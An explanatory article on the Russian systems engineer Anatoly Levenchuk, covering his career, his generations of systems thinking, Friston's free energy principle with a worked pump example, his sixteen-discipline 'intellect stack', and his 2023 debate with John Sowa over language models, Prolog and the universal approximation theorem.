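# Anatoly Levenchuk on artificial intelligence, systems thinking and the future of intelligence

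## Who is Anatoly Levenchuk, and what does he mean by systems thinking?

Anatoly Levenchuk (born 1958) is a Russian systems engineer, management consultant, textbook author and teacher. Systems engineers are responsible for large technical projects as a whole. They work out what a power station or a ship has to do, which parts it needs, and how the many specialists who build it can agree. Levenchuk applied this approach to thinking. He treats intelligence as something people can build and improve in a person, a company or a machine, and he has written about AI for about two decades, mostly in Russian.

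### From chemistry to consulting

Levenchuk gave the early dates of his career himself, in a July 2023 argument with John Sowa, a computer scientist and veteran of logic-based AI. They were writing on the mailing list of the Ontolog Forum, a community of people who build formal descriptions of knowledge. Sowa had told him to read up on the history of the field, and Levenchuk answered with his own history in a letter, which Sowa (2023) copied beneath his reply, *No difference between a data ontology and a world ontology*. Levenchuk wrote his first program in 1975, in Algol. From 1977 he worked on pattern recognition in chemistry, where a program finds regularities in data. From 1980 he worked on symbolic AI, where people write down facts and rules for the machine, so by his early twenties he had worked in both of the big traditions of AI. In 1985 he developed an editor for the knowledge inside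 an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by following such rules.

Levenchuk took his degree in chemistry at Rostov State University in southern Russia. According to TechInvestLab's *Levenchuk Anatoly*, a biography from 2000, he then worked in the university's computing centre, led a group of programmers at a medical college, and in 1987 founded a computer science club that was one of the city's first market enterprises. He moved to Moscow in 1989 and became a consultant.

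In the 1990s Levenchuk consulted mostly on the Russian securities market, which did not yet exist. He managed projects behind the country's first share offerings without paper certificates and its first securities registrar service, and advised the federal securities commission. In 1999 and 2000 he was chief adviser on the reorganisation of Omskenergo, the pilot project for restructuring the national electric power system. Ontolog Forum's *Anatoly Levenchuk* also lists later engineering work, including a reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry (2008–2011) and a catalogue of shipbuilding equipment (2011). He also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering.

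Levenchuk talks about a company, a reactor and a person's mind in the same engineering terms, which can puzzle newcomers. He probably does so because ten years of designing stock registrars and breaking up power utilities got him used to treating organisations as things that people design, with other people among the parts.

Outsiders can still inspect one piece of his software, dot15926, an open-source editor from his company TechInvestLab. It works with ISO 15926, an international standard for sharing data about process plants such as oil and gas facilities. The designer, the builder and the operator of a plant each keep their own databases, often with different names for the same pump, and the standard gives them a common library of types. Engineers can use the editor to explore that library, check it for errors and add to it, partly by automatic mapping from outside sources. TechInvestLab's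 *15926 Editor* describes the team's aim of making it for ISO 15926 what Protégé, a popular editor, became for the Web Ontology Language. Ontolog Forum dates version 1.2 to November 2012. A beta of version 1.5 was out by September 2014, and by Levenchuk's account work stopped about a year later. He no longer sees hand-built formal descriptions as the main route to AI, but he has kept the idea behind them, that people who work together should agree on which kinds of thing they are talking about.

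### The school and the blog

Levenchuk has taught systems thinking at universities every year since 2012 and has repeatedly revised his textbook on it. Aisystant's *Introduction* to the course lists two versions in 2014 and 2015, a book in February 2018 with a simultaneous Coursera course, further revisions, and a ninth rewriting still in progress in December 2023. Some of the changes are substantial, so the year matters when quoting him on systems thinking. In January 2023, for example, he dropped the section on requirements, arguing that requirements engineering had disappeared as a separate practice.

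The course moved online in 2019 at the School of Systems Management, where Levenchuk was scientific head. His slides *Системное мышление в инженерии предприятий* ("Systems thinking in enterprise engineering") present the school as a kind of fitness training for professional thought in management, systems engineering and even dance. In them he complains that other schools teach only "antiquarian thinking". By 2023 he was signing his work as scientific director of Aisystant, which offers the same family of courses, though Forgeplan's *FPF*, an outside explainer from 2026, still places him on the faculty of the School of Systems Management.

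Aisystant now grants qualifications at eight levels, from "Freshman" to "Public Figure", modelled on the European Qualifications Framework. Graduates earn a qualification by showing at an evaluation session what they have changed in their own work, not through course grades. The instructors and a Methodological Council decide whether to grant it, and it lapses after three years because methods go out of date. The school is small, with about 120 students a day according to the Ontolog Forum's biography. Levenchuk is still publishing, and his *First Principles Framework (FPF)*, a specification of reasoning patterns for people and AI agents, reached a new version in July 2026, according to its title page (Levenchuk, 2026).

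Much of his thinking appears first, or only, on his blog, "Laboratory Log" (Лабораторный журнал). He writes it in Russian on LiveJournal, and readers can also follow it on Telegram, VKontakte and FreeFeed. SQA Days' speaker profile, *Левенчук Анатолий*, credits him with almost 20 years of blogging. The latest talk it lists is from 2023, which suggests he started in the early 2000s. According to the Ontolog Forum, the blog has more than 3,000 subscribers. He uses it to try out ideas, as its title suggests, and in the course introduction he thanks its readers for comments that helped shape the text.

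### A few words and what he means by them

For Levenchuk, a *system* is a physical whole made of interacting parts, with properties that the parts alone lack. Engineers call such properties emergent. In his example, a clock shows the time, but its gears do not, and neither does the house that contains the clock. The property belongs to one level, so someone who looks a level too low or too high will miss it.

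He means "physical" strictly. Since May 2023 the course has forbidden students to treat a process or a behaviour as a system. An earlier edition used a social dance as an example, but he rewrote it, and the noun "dance" is now taboo in the course because the system is the dancer, and dancing is what the dancer does. Levenchuk (2023) gives the reason for this rule in *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking*, a short paper in English that is the most compact statement of his position. He argues that when the thing under discussion is physical, every description of it has a guaranteed grounding, so two people who disagree can go and look at it.

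An *ontology* is an explicit account of which kinds of object a field distinguishes and how they are related. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists. Levenchuk's use is closer to the engineer's, but he also thinks of an ontology as a tool for directing attention. A team uses it to decide which objects are worth watching, instead of attending to whatever is most noticeable. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he treats an ontology as a guess that can be wrong, much as a scientific theory can. People propose a set of object types, criticise it, teach what survives, and correct it when work that relies on it runs into trouble.

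A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers build chatbots and AI agents on top of it. Levenchuk distinguishes the network itself from the larger system around it, which includes memory, tools and users. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. *Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour fit what people intend and value, though Levenchuk sometimes uses the term in a weaker sense. In his letter to Sowa, he described the model behind his school's question-answering service as "more aligned" with the task, meaning only that further training had made it better at answering questions.

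### Wholes in their surroundings

Levenchuk describes systems thinking as a way of managing attention in projects too complex for anyone to hold in mind at once. It lets people think about one important thing at a time while still keeping track of how the pieces interact. In the 2023 paper, he divides the history of systems thinking into generations, each of which keeps what the previous one achieved.

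The first began in the 1940s with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Physicists had long separated a body from its environment to study it. Bertalanffy looked at the whole world this way, as systems that interact and contain other systems. The writer Arthur Koestler later coined the word "holon" for something that is both a whole with its own parts and a part of something bigger, such as a team, which has members and belongs to a company. The idea of a life cycle, in which a system is born, grows and breeds, also came from biology.

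Levenchuk uses a pair of scissors to explain a distinction he finds in this generation and considers hard to learn and easy to lose. Someone cutting paper would divide the scissors into a cutting unit and a handle, while someone assembling them at the factory would divide them into two halves and a screw. He calls the first division functional, because it is based on what the scissors do in use, and the second constructional, because it is based on how they are put together.

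He leaves the example there, but it can be taken further. No item on one list matches an item on the other, because each half of the scissors runs from the tip of a blade to a finger hole and so contains part of the cutting unit and part of the handle. Nor is one list a more detailed version of the other. If a customer complains that the scissors chew the paper, the complaint is about the cutting unit, but the factory has no cutting unit on its shelves. An engineer has to translate the complaint into a fault in a part the factory does make or stock, such as a half that may be blunt or a screw that may be loose. Much of engineering consists of this sort of translation, and it goes wrong when people believe they share a single list of parts.

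Levenchuk says the distinction matters because functional parts exist as such only while the system is working, and constructional parts matter while somebody is making it. When he asks students for functional parts, they tend to picture an exploded diagram, like those in repair manuals, with the components drawn apart from one another. The parts in such a drawing don't interact, so it doesn't show the properties of the whole. It also shows only one level of parts, where the working system has several. The course introduction compares the distinction to the integral, which mathematicians use ready-made rather than reinvent for each problem.

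None of this is a discovery of his, and he does not present it as one. The value lies in the drill.

### Systems that make other systems

The second generation of systems thinking starts with things that, unlike animals, do not grow themselves. Engineers deal mostly with things, such as scissors, that cannot reproduce and that people make with tools. They kept the term "life cycle", although Levenchuk remarks that it no longer referred to a life or a cycle. Besides the relation of part to whole, they needed the relation between a thing and its maker. Levenchuk calls the maker a constructor system, meaning a system, such as a team or a factory, that creates or changes another system. Constructors form chains. A factory makes the scissors, a machine-tool firm equips the factory, and so on back.

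He credits the idea above all to Peter Checkland, a British management scientist who wrote about it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Checkland is a slightly odd choice for an engineers' history, because he made his name with "soft systems methodology", which he developed for muddled human situations where engineering methods had worked badly. But the choice makes sense because the people along the chain want different things, such as a clean cut for the buyer and a cheap one for the factory manager.

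Two international standards made this routine. ISO 42010 covers descriptions of a system's architecture. Each role in a project has concerns, a description that answers them is a view, and the method for producing that description is a viewpoint. ISO 15288 covers the processes of a system's life, from conception to retirement. Levenchuk thinks wide use of these standards did more than any theory to give engineers a common vocabulary. People who share that vocabulary may still work on different objects. In *Target System and Collective System Thinking*, a page of the Aisystant course, different roles see different physical objects as their own target, and their joint work depends on agreeing which system they are creating together and where its boundaries lie.

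There was also a more formal branch, which included dot15926. ISO 15926 rests on a doctrine called 4D extensionalism, which treats an object as the whole stretch of space and time it fills. Two descriptions of the same stretch therefore describe the same object. If someone replaces the screw in the scissors on a Tuesday, the record simply lists one screw as part of the scissors until Tuesday and another from then on. Levenchuk puts the peak of this work between 2008 and 2013, the years of his own nuclear and shipbuilding contracts and of the editor's first releases, so his history of the second generation is best read as one participant's account.

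Its weak point, in his view, was the assumption that engineers conceive, design, build, run and scrap a system once, and then the project is over. This fits software badly because programmers keep changing a program for as long as anybody uses it, so his third generation adds continual redesign to the theory.

### One reader's objection

An engineer who writes the blog Psybertron responded to the English translation of the 2020 textbook in April 2022. *Definition as a Coffin?* is a friendly post by someone who already knew Levenchuk and a colleague of his, and who calls them the smartest people he had ever met. He recommends the book after reading less than a tenth of its 358 pages, so his recommendation is weak evidence of its quality. His remarks on definitions are more useful because they draw on his years of compiling technical dictionaries.

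Levenchuk borrows a line from the Russian philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky: "A definition is a coffin for a dead thought." Levenchuk argues that words get their meanings statistically, from use in many contexts. In his view, a reader learns what a term means from diagrams and long stretches of text about different situations, and hardly at all from its definition. He advises teams to put off naming an object for as long as they can, and to talk in the meantime about what it does and what it is connected to.

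Psybertron agrees that no definition of anything in an open, changing project will stay adequate, but he would still write the definition down. He compares it to a fence between neighbours. A boundary dispute is easier to settle when both sides know where the line was, and anyone who finds an old fence in the forest should assume that somebody had a reason to put it there.

The correction is fair, and Levenchuk's own practice is closer to it than the coffin line suggests. As a teacher, he restricts which words can be used, banning the noun "dance" and requiring "tools" instead of "technologies". He seems to think the words can change from one edition to the next, as long as everyone can still tell a physical object from a process and a thing from its maker.

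## How does he think intelligence arises and improves?

Levenchuk regards evolution and learning as one physical process, which runs at different speeds in molecules, animals and engineering firms. In his view, even a molecule has a trace of agency, and people can strengthen their own intelligence by choosing what to learn. He sets out most of the theory in the second half of his 2023 paper, where he calls it third-generation systems thinking. Little of the theory originated with him. When a member of the Ontolog Forum remarked in November 2022 that an earlier draft covered very diverse subjects, Levenchuk replied in *Towards the ontology of third generation systems approach* that his contribution was "harmonizing" other people's research.

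### Designs that evolve

The first two generations of systems thinking dealt with a system at work and a system under construction. The third adds the longer period over which the design itself changes. Someone cutting paper needs to consider only the scissors at work, and the factory needs to consider how they are made, but a firm that has been improving its scissors for decades has to consider all three periods. Levenchuk calls the stored design information of an engineered system its memome, the counterpart of a genome. Techno-evolution is the continuing improvement of engineered systems through changes to their designs.

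An animal carries its genome in its cells, but a product's memome stays with the team or factory that makes it, usually as digital files that anyone can copy without errors. Levenchuk explains the difference with an imaginary "techno-crab". When a real crab has a poor claw, evolution can remove the claw only along with the whole crab, however good its legs and eyes are. Engineers of a techno-crab can try out many claws in simulation, build only those that do well, and fit one to a crab already in use. This works best if the crab is modular, meaning that its parts interact as little as possible, because replacing a claw that shared muscles with the legs would require replacing the legs too.

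The changes also differ, because genes mutate at random, whereas an engineer proposes a new claw for a reason. Levenchuk calls the engineer's changes "smart mutations", and he told the forum that techno-evolution is therefore not Darwinian. Smart mutations make the speed he claims for techno-evolution believable, but they also weaken the comparison with biology. Darwin's theory was remarkable because it explained good design without a designer. Techno-evolution begins with designers who are already intelligent, so it can explain why their products improve but not where their intelligence came from. Levenchuk needs the physics later in the paper to explain that.

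In practice he is describing what software firms do when they continually release small changes. He says rocket builders now work this way too, testing the next version of an engine before the first has flown and improving the design with each new rocket. Architects in such a project try to keep the parts separable over the years, while developers want more functions now and may let the structure deteriorate for a while, which engineers call technical debt. Levenchuk considers this conflict productive. He also distinguishes techno-evolution from "field refinement". If a mechanic strengthens the claw of one techno-crab, the next one still leaves the factory with the old claw, because the memome has not changed.

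Open-endedness, a process's capacity to keep producing new things without settling into a final state, is a related problem in biology. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros, whom Levenchuk cites, called it "the last grand challenge you've never heard of" in the title of a 2017 article. Because an open-ended project doesn't end with the customer accepting the product, as an ordinary one does, Levenchuk judges it by whether the product keeps adapting as its surroundings and its makers change.

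### Makers that stay the same

Levenchuk bases his general account of makers on constructor theory, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed. A constructor is a physical device that can repeatedly change its surroundings in a specified way while staying the same itself. A catalyst molecule is a constructor because it comes out of one reaction ready for the next. Robots with computers inside them and living beings are also constructors. Sufficiently advanced constructors can copy themselves, and then they too can evolve.

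With this definition Levenchuk can describe a factory and an enzyme in the same terms, and treat brains and electronic computers alike. He counts a living mathematician as a universal computer, one that can in principle carry out any computation another computer can. Treating brains as computers helps him with a problem in his definition of a system. He says the parts of a system interact, but some things people want to call systems have parts that never meet, such as the members of a scattered community. He answers that these parts interact inside the computer or brain that reasons about them. This seems strange, because two social engineers with different ideas would then have two different communities. They could no longer settle their disagreement by going to look, though he insisted on physical systems so that people could do that.

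An intelligent agent changes as it learns, unlike Deutsch's constructor, which stays the same. Levenchuk takes his account of learning from the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

### Surprise and free energy

Active inference is Friston's theory that agents perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. It rests on the free energy principle. Hohwy writes in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* that organisms act to keep themselves in the states they expect to be in, and do this by minimising their free energy. The term comes from thermodynamics, where a quantity of the same name occupies the same place in similar formulas, but here it doesn't refer to the energy that drives a motor.

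Suppose that an observation *o* has a hidden cause *s*. The agent has a model p(o,s), which gives the probability of each cause together with each observation, and a current belief q(s) about the cause. Its free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] ≥ −ln p(o)

where E_q is an average over the possible causes, weighted by the agent's belief. The right-hand side, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation was improbable. To see why F cannot fall below it, write p(o,s) as p(s|o) × p(o), where p(s|o) is the correct belief about the cause once *o* has happened. F then equals the surprise plus the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o). That average measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct one, and it is never negative.

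An engineer thinks a pump is equally likely to be worn or sound. A warning light comes on for 90% of worn pumps and 20% of sound ones, and now it is on. Under the engineer's model, the probability of this was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the surprise is −ln 0.55, or 0.598 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If the engineer ignores the light and stays at 50%, F is 0.857. If the engineer moves to a 70% belief that the pump is worn, F falls to 0.639. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief as 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, where F equals the surprise of 0.598. If the engineer overreacts and jumps to 95%, F rises to 0.675.

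The same sum can also be split into a penalty for changing beliefs and a penalty for predicting poorly. Of the 0.598 nats at the correct belief, 0.219 measure how far the engineer has moved from the starting opinion, and 0.379 measure how poorly the new opinion still predicts the light. An agent that minimises F therefore shifts its beliefs only as long as the gain in accuracy exceeds the added penalty for changing them. With two possible causes, this method is unnecessary because the surprise takes one line to calculate. With millions of causes, the exact sum is impractical to calculate, but an agent may still be able to lower F step by step.

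The engineer cannot make the light less surprising than it was by changing beliefs. To have fewer surprises in future, the engineer has to act, for example by replacing a worn bearing so that the light stays off, as it usually does on a pump in good condition. LessWrong's *Free Energy Principle* describes perception and action as similar inference problems. Perception lowers the free energy of what the agent senses now, and action lowers the free energy it expects later.

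Levenchuk takes from Friston the idea that an agent stays in existence by keeping a good model of the world and of itself. Friston and three collaborators, Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin, had already extended this idea from people down to elementary particles, and Levenchuk follows them in calling a molecule a "proto-agent". His own addition is mostly about education. If agents survive by predicting well, it matters which objects they try to predict, and he wants an ontology to supply those objects. An apprentice who has never heard of bearings cannot suspect one when a pump's warning light comes on. Teaching apprentices the right objects should make them better at predicting before any pump has failed.

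### The neurons that learned Pong

In the 2023 paper, Levenchuk calls the creation of a "learnable hybrot", a combination of living neurons and a machine, one of the strongest confirmations of this theory. He is referring to an experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong when connected to a simulated game-world. Levenchuk argues that, under the free energy principle, a sufficiently complex system capable of learning must act in ways that make its surroundings more predictable, as the neurons did.

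The result is striking, but it is weaker support than Levenchuk suggests. The theory that neurons repeat whatever has worked before also predicts that they would get better at Pong. Favouring Friston's theory over that one would take an experiment in which the two predict different behaviour, and Levenchuk mentions only that the neurons learned. Had they failed, his wording would have let him say that the culture was not complex enough for the principle to show. Friston was also one of the article's ten authors, so this is not an independent test of his theory, though that is no reason to distrust the data. The article's title attributes "sentience" to the neurons, which is a much larger claim than learning and one that Levenchuk's argument doesn't need.

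Other readers have made a broader complaint, that the principle is too general to test. One of them, in a long comment under the LessWrong post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, described cornering Friston after a guest lecture and then spending several days trying to apply the literature to the multi-armed bandit, a standard exercise in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best. The commenter found that few of the papers had concrete examples, that those that did often skipped important steps, and that they did not all use the same model. The comment concludes that the principle is "more a design principle than a specific model". Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, finds the theory exciting but complains that Friston "isn't very good at explaining what exactly the theory says".

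A defender can accept the commenter's description. Physicists use calculus, which nobody tests in a laboratory, to write equations that experiments can refute, and a neuroscientist can likewise use the free energy principle to build a refutable model of particular neurons. The principle also applies only to systems with a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass, and a critic can ask whether a given system has one.

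This is a reasonable defence of Friston, but Levenchuk cannot use it without giving up his Pong argument. If the principle is a tool for building models, the neurons' behaviour can confirm only a particular model of them. This is a bigger problem for him than for most of Friston's readers, because he holds his own theories to Popper's standard.

### Conflict between levels

Active inference describes how an agent persists and learns during its life. To explain how agents came to exist, Levenchuk uses the work of two physicists, Vitaly Vanchurin and Mikhail Katsnelson, and two biologists, Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf. They noticed that thermodynamics, machine learning and evolutionary biology use formulas of the same form, and proposed that evolution is learning at many levels at once. As Levenchuk presents their theory, evolution adjusts the structure of molecules, cells and organisms to reduce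 free energy, much as a neural network learns by adjusting its connections to reduce its error.

The adjustment never finishes because the levels conflict with each other. Vanchurin and colleagues call these conflicts "frustrations", a term from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. For example, three magnets at the corners of a triangle may each tend to point the opposite way from both neighbours. Two of them can point in opposite directions, but the third must then point the same way as one of them, so no arrangement makes every pair opposite. Similar conflicts occur in living things. A cell that divides as fast as it can does well as a cell, but it may kill the animal it belongs to.

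Evolution therefore settles into compromises that are better than their near neighbours but not the best possible. Occasionally it finds a much better compromise by adding a level, as when single cells formed the first multicellular organisms. Levenchuk sees the same pattern in engineering, where transistors went into chips, chips into computers, and computers into data centres and global networks. He concludes that the number of levels will inevitably grow. The comparison is suggestive, but "inevitably" is a strong word. His main support is a 2018 paper by Wolf, Katsnelson and Koonin that uses biological examples, which he extends to everything else because he thinks its reasoning does not depend on scale. But formulas of the same form can describe quite different things, so the extension doesn't deserve much confidence until someone measures frustration in, say, a computer network.

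Mihai Nadin objected on the forum that nobody can explain living things in terms of cause and effect alone. Levenchuk answered that the world he describes is deterministic but unpredictable in principle, and that people waste time when they use one word for both determinism and predictability. This answers a charge of fatalism, but Nadin seems to have been asking for a different kind of explanation of life, which Levenchuk did not offer.

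*Systems Approach 3.0*, a text from Levenchuk's school Aisystant, applies the idea to human affairs. It teaches that countries go to war with each other or fall apart because of quarrels among their own communities, and that the arrangements that survive are those that best reconcile several levels at once. It advises engineers to at least try to list all the conflicts, including those on levels where they do not work.

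### Sixteen disciplines

Levenchuk holds that people can be taught to be more intelligent through the intelligence stack, an ordered set of general thinking disciplines. The school defines intelligence as skill in handling new kinds of problems. Aisystant's *System thinking as a strong/universal/common* distinguishes a problem, where nobody yet knows what to do, from a task, which has a known method and known resources. Intelligence turns problems into tasks. A plumber uses an applied skill to replace a standard valve, but needs intelligence when the pipes in an old house match nothing in the manual.

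The descriptions below follow Aisystant's *Composition of thinking methods of the intellect stack*, starting from the bottom of the stack.

| Discipline | What students learn |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | to pick an object out of its background and name it |
| Composure | to keep attention on that object, with the help of written notes |
| Semantics | to tell physical objects from abstract ones, and both from the signs for them |
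| Mathematics | how abstract objects behave |
| Physics | how physical objects behave, and which mathematics describes them |
| Theory of concepts | to sort objects into types and relate them to each other |
| Ontology | to model the world on several levels of abstraction |
| Algorithmics | how brains and computers carry out reasoning as computation |
| Logic | which ways of reasoning give results fit to act on |
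| Rationality | to decide and act under uncertainty |
| Research | to guess at explanations, then criticise and test them |
| Aesthetics | how a created thing changes the agents who encounter it |
| Ethics | which goals are acceptable when levels conflict |
| Rhetoric | to persuade others to act, or not to |
| Methodology | to describe, compare and choose ways of working |
| Systems engineering | to create and change systems so that the world improves |

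Ideas from both Friston and Vanchurin are recognisable in this curriculum. The school presents research as protection against the universe's many unpleasant surprises, and aesthetics as the study of how a work changes people's models of themselves and their confidence in those models. Ethics, as the school teaches it, is about frustrations, and students consider whether to kill a group of people infected with a deadly virus to save humanity. The school calls the role of looking for the best result across levels "conscience".

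The disciplines are ordered so that lower ones help explain higher ones. Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person* compares this to learning arithmetic before integrals. A student of rhetoric needs the theory of concepts to handle metaphors, and ethics to avoid talking people into something bad. But the school's account of semantics already relies on mathematics and physics, which stand above it. The school admits that the disciplines are closely intertwined, that it "isn't very clear" which of them supports which, and that it chose the sequence mainly for teaching. Aisystant's *Intellect Stack and Self-Development Stack* calls the order approximate and the whole structure a lattice, which fits the material better than a stack does.

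The list has changed at least once. In the descriptions of two 2020 talks, preserved by SQA Days, Levenchuk treats systems thinking as a separate discipline in the stack. By his July 2023 talk, there are sixteen disciplines and systems thinking is no longer one of them. The school now spreads it across the others, taking the word "system" from physics, the levels from ontology, and the way one system creates another from methodology. The 2024 course has the same sixteen in the same order. One apparent change is only a difference in translation, since "composure" and "coherence" are English names for the same discipline. The school expects real changes, and warns students against textbooks on these subjects from before about 2017.

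There is little evidence that the training works. Aisystant asserts that a trained person without talent will easily outperform an untrained gifted one, and that inborn IQ matters little by comparison. It cites no study for this, only the example of Mowgli, the boy raised by wolves in Kipling's stories, who it says would not even be able to speak. That example shows that people need some education, but not that these sixteen subjects are better than an ordinary engineering degree. *Education for educated 2020*, an admiring review of Levenchuk's book of that year, repeats the course's promise that students become smarter and get results faster, but this is a testimonial from someone who took the course, not a measured result.

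The closest thing to quantitative evidence comes from a June 2020 talk that followed up one of Levenchuk's own. Sergei Pchelyakov was to describe a project that was running 20% late at its midpoint but finished almost 20% early after the team adopted methods based on systems thinking. This is a single project with no similar one for comparison, and late projects sometimes recover for other reasons. It also concerns applied engineering and management methods, which the school distinguishes from intelligence. A proper test of intelligence as the school defines it would give trained and untrained people problems new to both groups.

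Levenchuk's views on machines suggest an easier way to run such a test. In the 2022 thread he proposed "the same schools for any general intelligence", whether human, artificial or collective. He reasoned that any learner with limited computing power has to ignore most of the world, and that a good ontology directs its attention to the objects that matter. Machine-learning researchers call such a built-in or learned preference an inductive bias. Unlike a student, a model can be copied, so a developer can train one copy on the sixteen disciplines and another on an equal amount of different text, then give both the same unfamiliar problems.

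## What has he said about neural networks, language models and AGI?

Levenchuk used to build the kind of knowledge base that language models have largely replaced. In February 2014 the Ontology Summit, a yearly event linked to the Ontolog Forum, launched a hackathon. One project combined separate data sets about anime and manga (Japanese cartoons and comics), and its team recorded the types of object in dot15926, the editor from Levenchuk's company. In the July 2023 thread with Sowa, Levenchuk said he would now do this project with LLMs and LoRA models, which are small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular character or style. One website already listed 1,501 of these, mostly for anime, and he thought of each as a small ontology.

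He also reinterpreted the work of 2014. In his view, the essential step was deciding which objects in the anime world were of interest, and the neural networks in the team's heads had done that too. The editor only stored the result. If that is right, an ontologist has no reason in principle to object to an artificial network choosing the objects.

Calling a LoRA model an ontology stretches the word's meaning, though. Such a model may draw a character consistently, but nobody can tell from its millions of numbers whether it represents the character's twin as a different person. Levenchuk's 2022 paper starts from a definition of ontology as an explicit, formal specification. A year later he wanted the word to cover any model of the world, explicit or not.

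### Why he stopped betting on hand-built knowledge

In that paper Levenchuk wrote that interest in formal ontologies had faded after 2013 because people no longer saw them as progress towards AI, and that renaming them "knowledge graphs" had not helped. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "pump, has part, bearing". Supporters of the Semantic Web had expected websites everywhere to publish their data in roughly this form. He wrote that this never happened and that semantic technologies "remain niche". His judgement was sound about the route to AI but too harsh on the software, since search engines and many large firms rely on knowledge graphs.

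IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, seems to have done a lot to persuade him. He attended a forum meeting about it and still drew on it twelve years later in the thread with Sowa. As he remembered it, Watson's builders kept whole texts, including screenplays, fiction and Wikipedia, rather than recoding them as an ontology, because a small set of relations would have lost subtle details that a question might depend on. They also added a list of a couple of hundred very general types, which by his account raised the rate of valid answers by about 12–14%. He had seen something similar in his own field, where an industrial project used only 201 types from the enormous ISO 15926 library.

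Levenchuk also reminded Sowa that in 2011 he had praised Watson over Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense as logic, because Watson's team "did not waste time defining millions of axioms". Sowa answered that IBM had needed to bring Michael McCord out of retirement, and that McCord's engine, written in the logic language Prolog, far outperformed the one IBM had designed for the Semantic Web. Both men can be right, because a program can use Prolog to analyse a question while the material that answers it stays in plain text.

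By 28 March 2023 Levenchuk's school was answering students' questions with a vector database and an LLM. In such a system, software splits the textbooks into passages, and a neural network turns each passage and each student's question into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The database finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and the LLM uses them to write an answer. The school used GPT-3.5-turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model that Levenchuk considered good enough for simple questions. Calling the model took six lines of Python, and each answer linked to the parts of the course it drew on.

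Nobody has to decide in advance which relations matter, which appeals to someone who has spent years deciding. The drawback is that questions about a complete set may get incomplete answers. A knowledge graph can return every pump that contains a certain bearing, while a search for similar passages may miss a few without any indication. Developers have since brought knowledge graphs back as an aid to LLMs, often using an LLM to extract the triples. Levenchuk had allowed for this in 2023, when he listed triple stores among the memories such a system could use.

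### Sowa's case for Prolog

Sowa recognised three formal kinds of reasoning. Induction generalises from cases, as when a mechanic who has seen many noisy pumps fail expects the next noisy one to fail. Deduction draws out what must be true if the premises are. Abduction guesses at an explanation, such as a worn bearing causing the noise. Sowa held that LLMs by themselves could only do induction, by analogy. When they seemed to deduce something, he said, they had found an example of the reasoning in their vast training text. He pointed to their poor arithmetic as a sign that they could not manage even simple multi-step reasoning.

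He wanted a logic engine to control the system, with the neural network as a component. His evidence came from his former company, VivoMind. In a 2010 comparison of 12 language-processing systems, VivoMind's Prolog system got 96% of the entries right, and the runner-up got 73%. The company had also checked a large body of old COBOL programs against 40 years of English manuals, emails and comments.

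Levenchuk did not dispute the results, but replied that the COBOL project looked for types of error known in advance, and that anyone can write an algorithm for that, "even in Fortran". A student, however, may ask anything, so the system has to do some reasoning before it can choose which tool to call. Levenchuk wrote of reasoning inside an LLM, but Sowa wanted to replace this with a program that reasons about the LLM from outside and that people can inspect.

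The 2010 scores have little bearing on this dispute, because none of the losing systems was an LLM. Levenchuk had newer scores from Claude 2, released that week, which got 88.0% on a large set of grade-school maths problems and 71.2% on a Python coding test. He called these results comparable with human performance, not above it. Most problems in the maths set take several steps. Sowa could still have replied that the training text contained similar problems, which would have been hard to disprove from a test score alone.

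### What the approximation theorem proves

Levenchuk's main argument came from mathematics. He wrote that neural networks can approximate any function, so that in theory they can emulate any device, including a theorem prover or a human being. He was relying on the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in several versions from 1989 on. In a standard version, *f* is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, and σ is a continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any error ε > 0, however small, there is a network with one hidden layer of some finite number N of units such that

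|f(x) − Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K

where the sum runs over the N units and aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ are the network's adjustable weights.

The function f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 illustrates the theorem. Suppose each unit outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Ten such units can draw ten straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The gap between the segments and the curve is at most 0.0025, or 0.000025 with a hundred units. The theorem's guarantee does not apply outside this range. At x = 2, the ten-unit network continues along its last segment and gives 2.9, but the right answer is 4.

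The theorem is weaker than Levenchuk made it sound. It covers continuous functions on a bounded region, while a theorem prover has to accept inputs of any length. Other theorems show that networks with a feedback loop and unlimited precision or memory can imitate any computer, but those networks are idealised machines. The first theorem also leaves open how large N must be, and for some functions N grows very fast with the number of inputs.

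Most importantly, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Suppose a panel has 50 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of a particular 25 are on. A small network can represent this rule exactly, but ordinary training on random examples usually fails to find it, because getting some of the 25 right brings the network no closer to the answer. Sowa's objection that networks are "definitely not capable of learning all possible functions" therefore does not contradict the theorem.

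James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, joined the thread to separate the two claims. An extensional definition of a function lists the right output for every input. An intensional definition describes what the function is supposed to do, such as "play the best possible move". Davenport accepted that, given the extensional definition, there are proofs that a network can approximate the function. But generally nobody can give that definition. For example, no one knows the right move in every position of the board game Go, and working them all out would be computationally intractable. Davenport thought some intensional definitions, such as that of the best possible Go player, were very hard if not impossible to meet.

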